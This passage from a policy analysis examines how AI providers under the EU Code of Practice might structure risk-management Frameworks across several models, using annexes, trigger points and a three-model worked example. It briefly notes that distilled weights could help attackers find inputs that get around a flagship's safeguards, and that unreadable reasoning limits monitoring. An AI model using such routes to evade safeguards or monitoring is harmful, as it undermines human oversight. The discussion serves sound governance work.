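A separate Framework is reasonable only if the answers to the last two questions are also yes. This will be rare within a single company, because models that share training data, test teams or servers are hard to understand in isolation, as are a teacher model and its student. The most plausible exception is a provider that has just acquired another laboratory. The laboratory may still have its own managers, computers, evaluators and risk tiers, and two Frameworks would then describe the arrangement more accurately than one. Even so, the two documents would need a common forecast and comparable tiers.

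Measured against this test, the proposed differences come out roughly as follows:

| Difference | What it can make unfit | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and autonomy | Evaluations, monitoring | Special rules for agents |
| Run-time compute | Trigger points | One more trigger point |
| Open weights | Safeguards, monitoring, safety margin | Special rules for open release |
| Internal use only | Safeguards, access rules | Special rules for internal use |
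| Distillation or merging | Trigger points based on training compute | A trigger point based on test scores |
| Unreadable reasoning | Evaluations and safeguards that rely on written reasoning | Other evidence and a wider margin |
| Intended use | Little by itself | A fuller description in the Model Report |

The question about adequacy matters most, and answering it takes judgement. A provider that has already decided to use one Framework will tend to find that it suits every model. It would help if someone outside the team that wrote the Framework answered the question, preferably someone who has tested the model.

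### One Framework with annexes

The middle course is a single Framework with an annex for each class of model that needs special rules. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained an optional outline with five parts: risk tiers and the mitigations linked to them, risk assessment, more detailed descriptions of technical mitigations, decisions on development and deployment, and governance. Using this outline, a provider could keep the tiers, the decision procedure and the governance rules in the common text, and put the assessment methods and technical mitigations that apply only to one class in that class's annex.

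The classes should depend on features that someone can check, such as whether a model can act through tools without approval for each step, or whether the provider plans to publish its weights. "Advanced models" or "enterprise models" would be poor classes because the provider could include or exclude almost any model.

A model may belong to more than one class. An open-weight agent would come under the annexes for both agents and open weights, and the stricter rule would apply where the two conflict. This is a considerable advantage over separate Frameworks, because a provider that gives tools to a chatbot model only has to apply one more annex, and the model keeps its place on the common scale.

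Annexes add relatively little work. In the earlier example with five models, the total was 21 units of work with a single Framework and 25 with separate Frameworks. Three annexes, each taking a fifth as much work as a Framework, would raise the single-Framework total to 21.6.

Annexes suffice as long as the common text still sets substantive rules for all the models. If every annex has its own tiers, acceptance criteria, security plan and responsible executive, the provider has several Frameworks in one document. It should then either bring the rules closer together or acknowledge that it runs separate systems. A provider could also go too far the other way by writing an annex for every model, which would create the duplication that a single Framework was supposed to avoid. A class can contain just one model if that model is truly unusual, but a company with ten models and ten annexes has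 probably been copying text between them.

### A provider with three models

Suppose a provider has three models above the systemic-risk threshold. The flagship, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is an agent that customers use through the provider's servers. The second is a smaller hosted model, distilled from the flagship in its own large training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The third is an open-weight model for text, images and speech, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has a different architecture and does much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. On a four-tier cyber scale, the flagship is at tier 3 and the other two are at tier 2.

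| Part of the Framework | Hosted flagship agent | Small distilled model | Open-weight multimodal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | The four compulsory risks, plus major accidents caused by unsupervised actions | Same method, with a check for risks from wider use | The four compulsory risks, plus non-consensual intimate images |
| Risk tiers | Common scale | Common scale | Common scale |
| Trigger points | Training compute, new tools, run-time compute | Progress towards the flagship's test scores | Training compute, new modalities, last check before the weights come out |
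| Evaluations | Long tasks with tools, in several settings | The flagship's tests, repeated on the small model | Image and speech tests, tests after hostile fine-tuning, no reliance on written reasoning |
| Safety measures | Filters, monitoring, limits on tools | Same filters and monitoring, tested again | Filtered training data, refusals that resist fine-tuning, limited access before open release |
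| Security Goal | Company-wide goal with the strictest controls | Same goal | Same goal until the weights are public |
| Responsibilities | Company-wide, with a manager for agents | Same people | Company-wide, with a named executive for the release decision |

A rule for trigger points written for one model can fail for another. Suppose the original Framework required lighter evaluations when training compute reached 10^25 FLOP and at every doubling after that. The flagship would be tested at 1, 2 and 4 × 10^25. The small model would be tested only once, at 10^25, when it had used 83% of its training compute. The open-weight model would be tested at 1 and 2 × 10^25 but not in the last third of its training, when the provider most needs to know whether it can safely publish the weights.

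The flagship needs an annex for agents, with tests that involve long tasks and trigger points that include changes the provider makes after training. The rest of the common Framework was probably written with the flagship in mind and should suit it.

The small model doesn't need a separate Framework or annex. Its risks come largely from what it learned from the flagship, so explaining them properly requires reference to the flagship. It needs the additional trigger point, and its safeguards need their own tests because distillation may weaken refusals. If the model is popular because it is cheap, the provider should also consider whether the number of users creates a risk that the flagship doesn't.

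The case for a separate Framework is strongest for the open-weight model. It can cause harm in different ways, the existing tests and safeguards are inadequate for it, and its architecture differs greatly from the flagship's. But its cyber tier has to be comparable with the flagship's, the same board oversees it, and its unreleased weights may be on the same servers. An annex for open weights, together with the common rule on unreadable reasoning, would cover the differences. If the model came from a recently acquired laboratory that still managed its own risks, a separate Framework would be justified until the provider had merged the two risk management systems.

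Separate Frameworks could also hide another connection between the models. If the open-weight model is more capable than the small one, publishing it frees the small model from the Code's security duties, because the Code exempts models weaker than a downloadable one. This is reasonable to the extent that a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But the small model was distilled from the flagship, so its weights might help an attacker find inputs that get around the flagship's safeguards. Someone at the company has to consider all three models before relaxing the small model's controls.

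### How a provider could misuse the criteria

A provider could divide its Framework to escape scrutiny. It might put a worrying new model under a second Framework with later trigger points, or reassess only one Framework after an incident. It might also claim that one Framework needs no public summary because it covers only low-risk models. That claim would fail, because the exemption depends on all of the signatory's models. The Code offers less protection against later trigger points, since it requires only that trigger points be appropriate and that the signatory justify them.

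Covering different models with one generally worded Framework is probably the more likely abuse, because it takes no extra work. The provider leaves the unusual model under the existing text, runs the flagship's tests on it and reports that it followed its Framework. No document is missing, so the AI Office has little reason to look more closely. A provider might even make two models' processes depend on each other to justify a joint Model Report.

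Providers could also misuse the model classes on which the annexes are based. A provider might describe a model as hosted, skip the rules for open weights and publish the weights two months later. The Code requires a new assessment before a deliberate material change, which should prevent this in most cases. The Framework could remove any doubt by requiring the provider to apply the open-weights annex before anyone outside the company can download a model, whatever the earlier plan was.

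The provider has to make the first decision about a model's class, because it knows about the model long before anyone else does. It should record which class it chose, which alternatives it considered and why the common rules are adequate. The Code of Practice already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. The choice of class seems to be one of these decisions. External evaluators could also say whether the provider's tests suited the model, since they will have used it themselves.

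The AI Office should be able to overrule the provider, but providers should not need its approval for every new model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. Compulsory approval could use up that limited capacity on routine cases. The second draft of the Code let providers ask the AI Office when they were in doubt about its definition of similar models. The same arrangement could work here for unusual models, with the provider applying the stricter of the possible rules until it gets an answer.

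A provider that divides its Framework should have to show that every model and every shared risk is still covered. A provider that keeps a very different model under its common Framework should have to name the differences and explain why its tests and safeguards still work for that model. If it can't name any differences between a text chatbot and an open-weight model that understands speech, the AI Office has good reason to ask for the test results.
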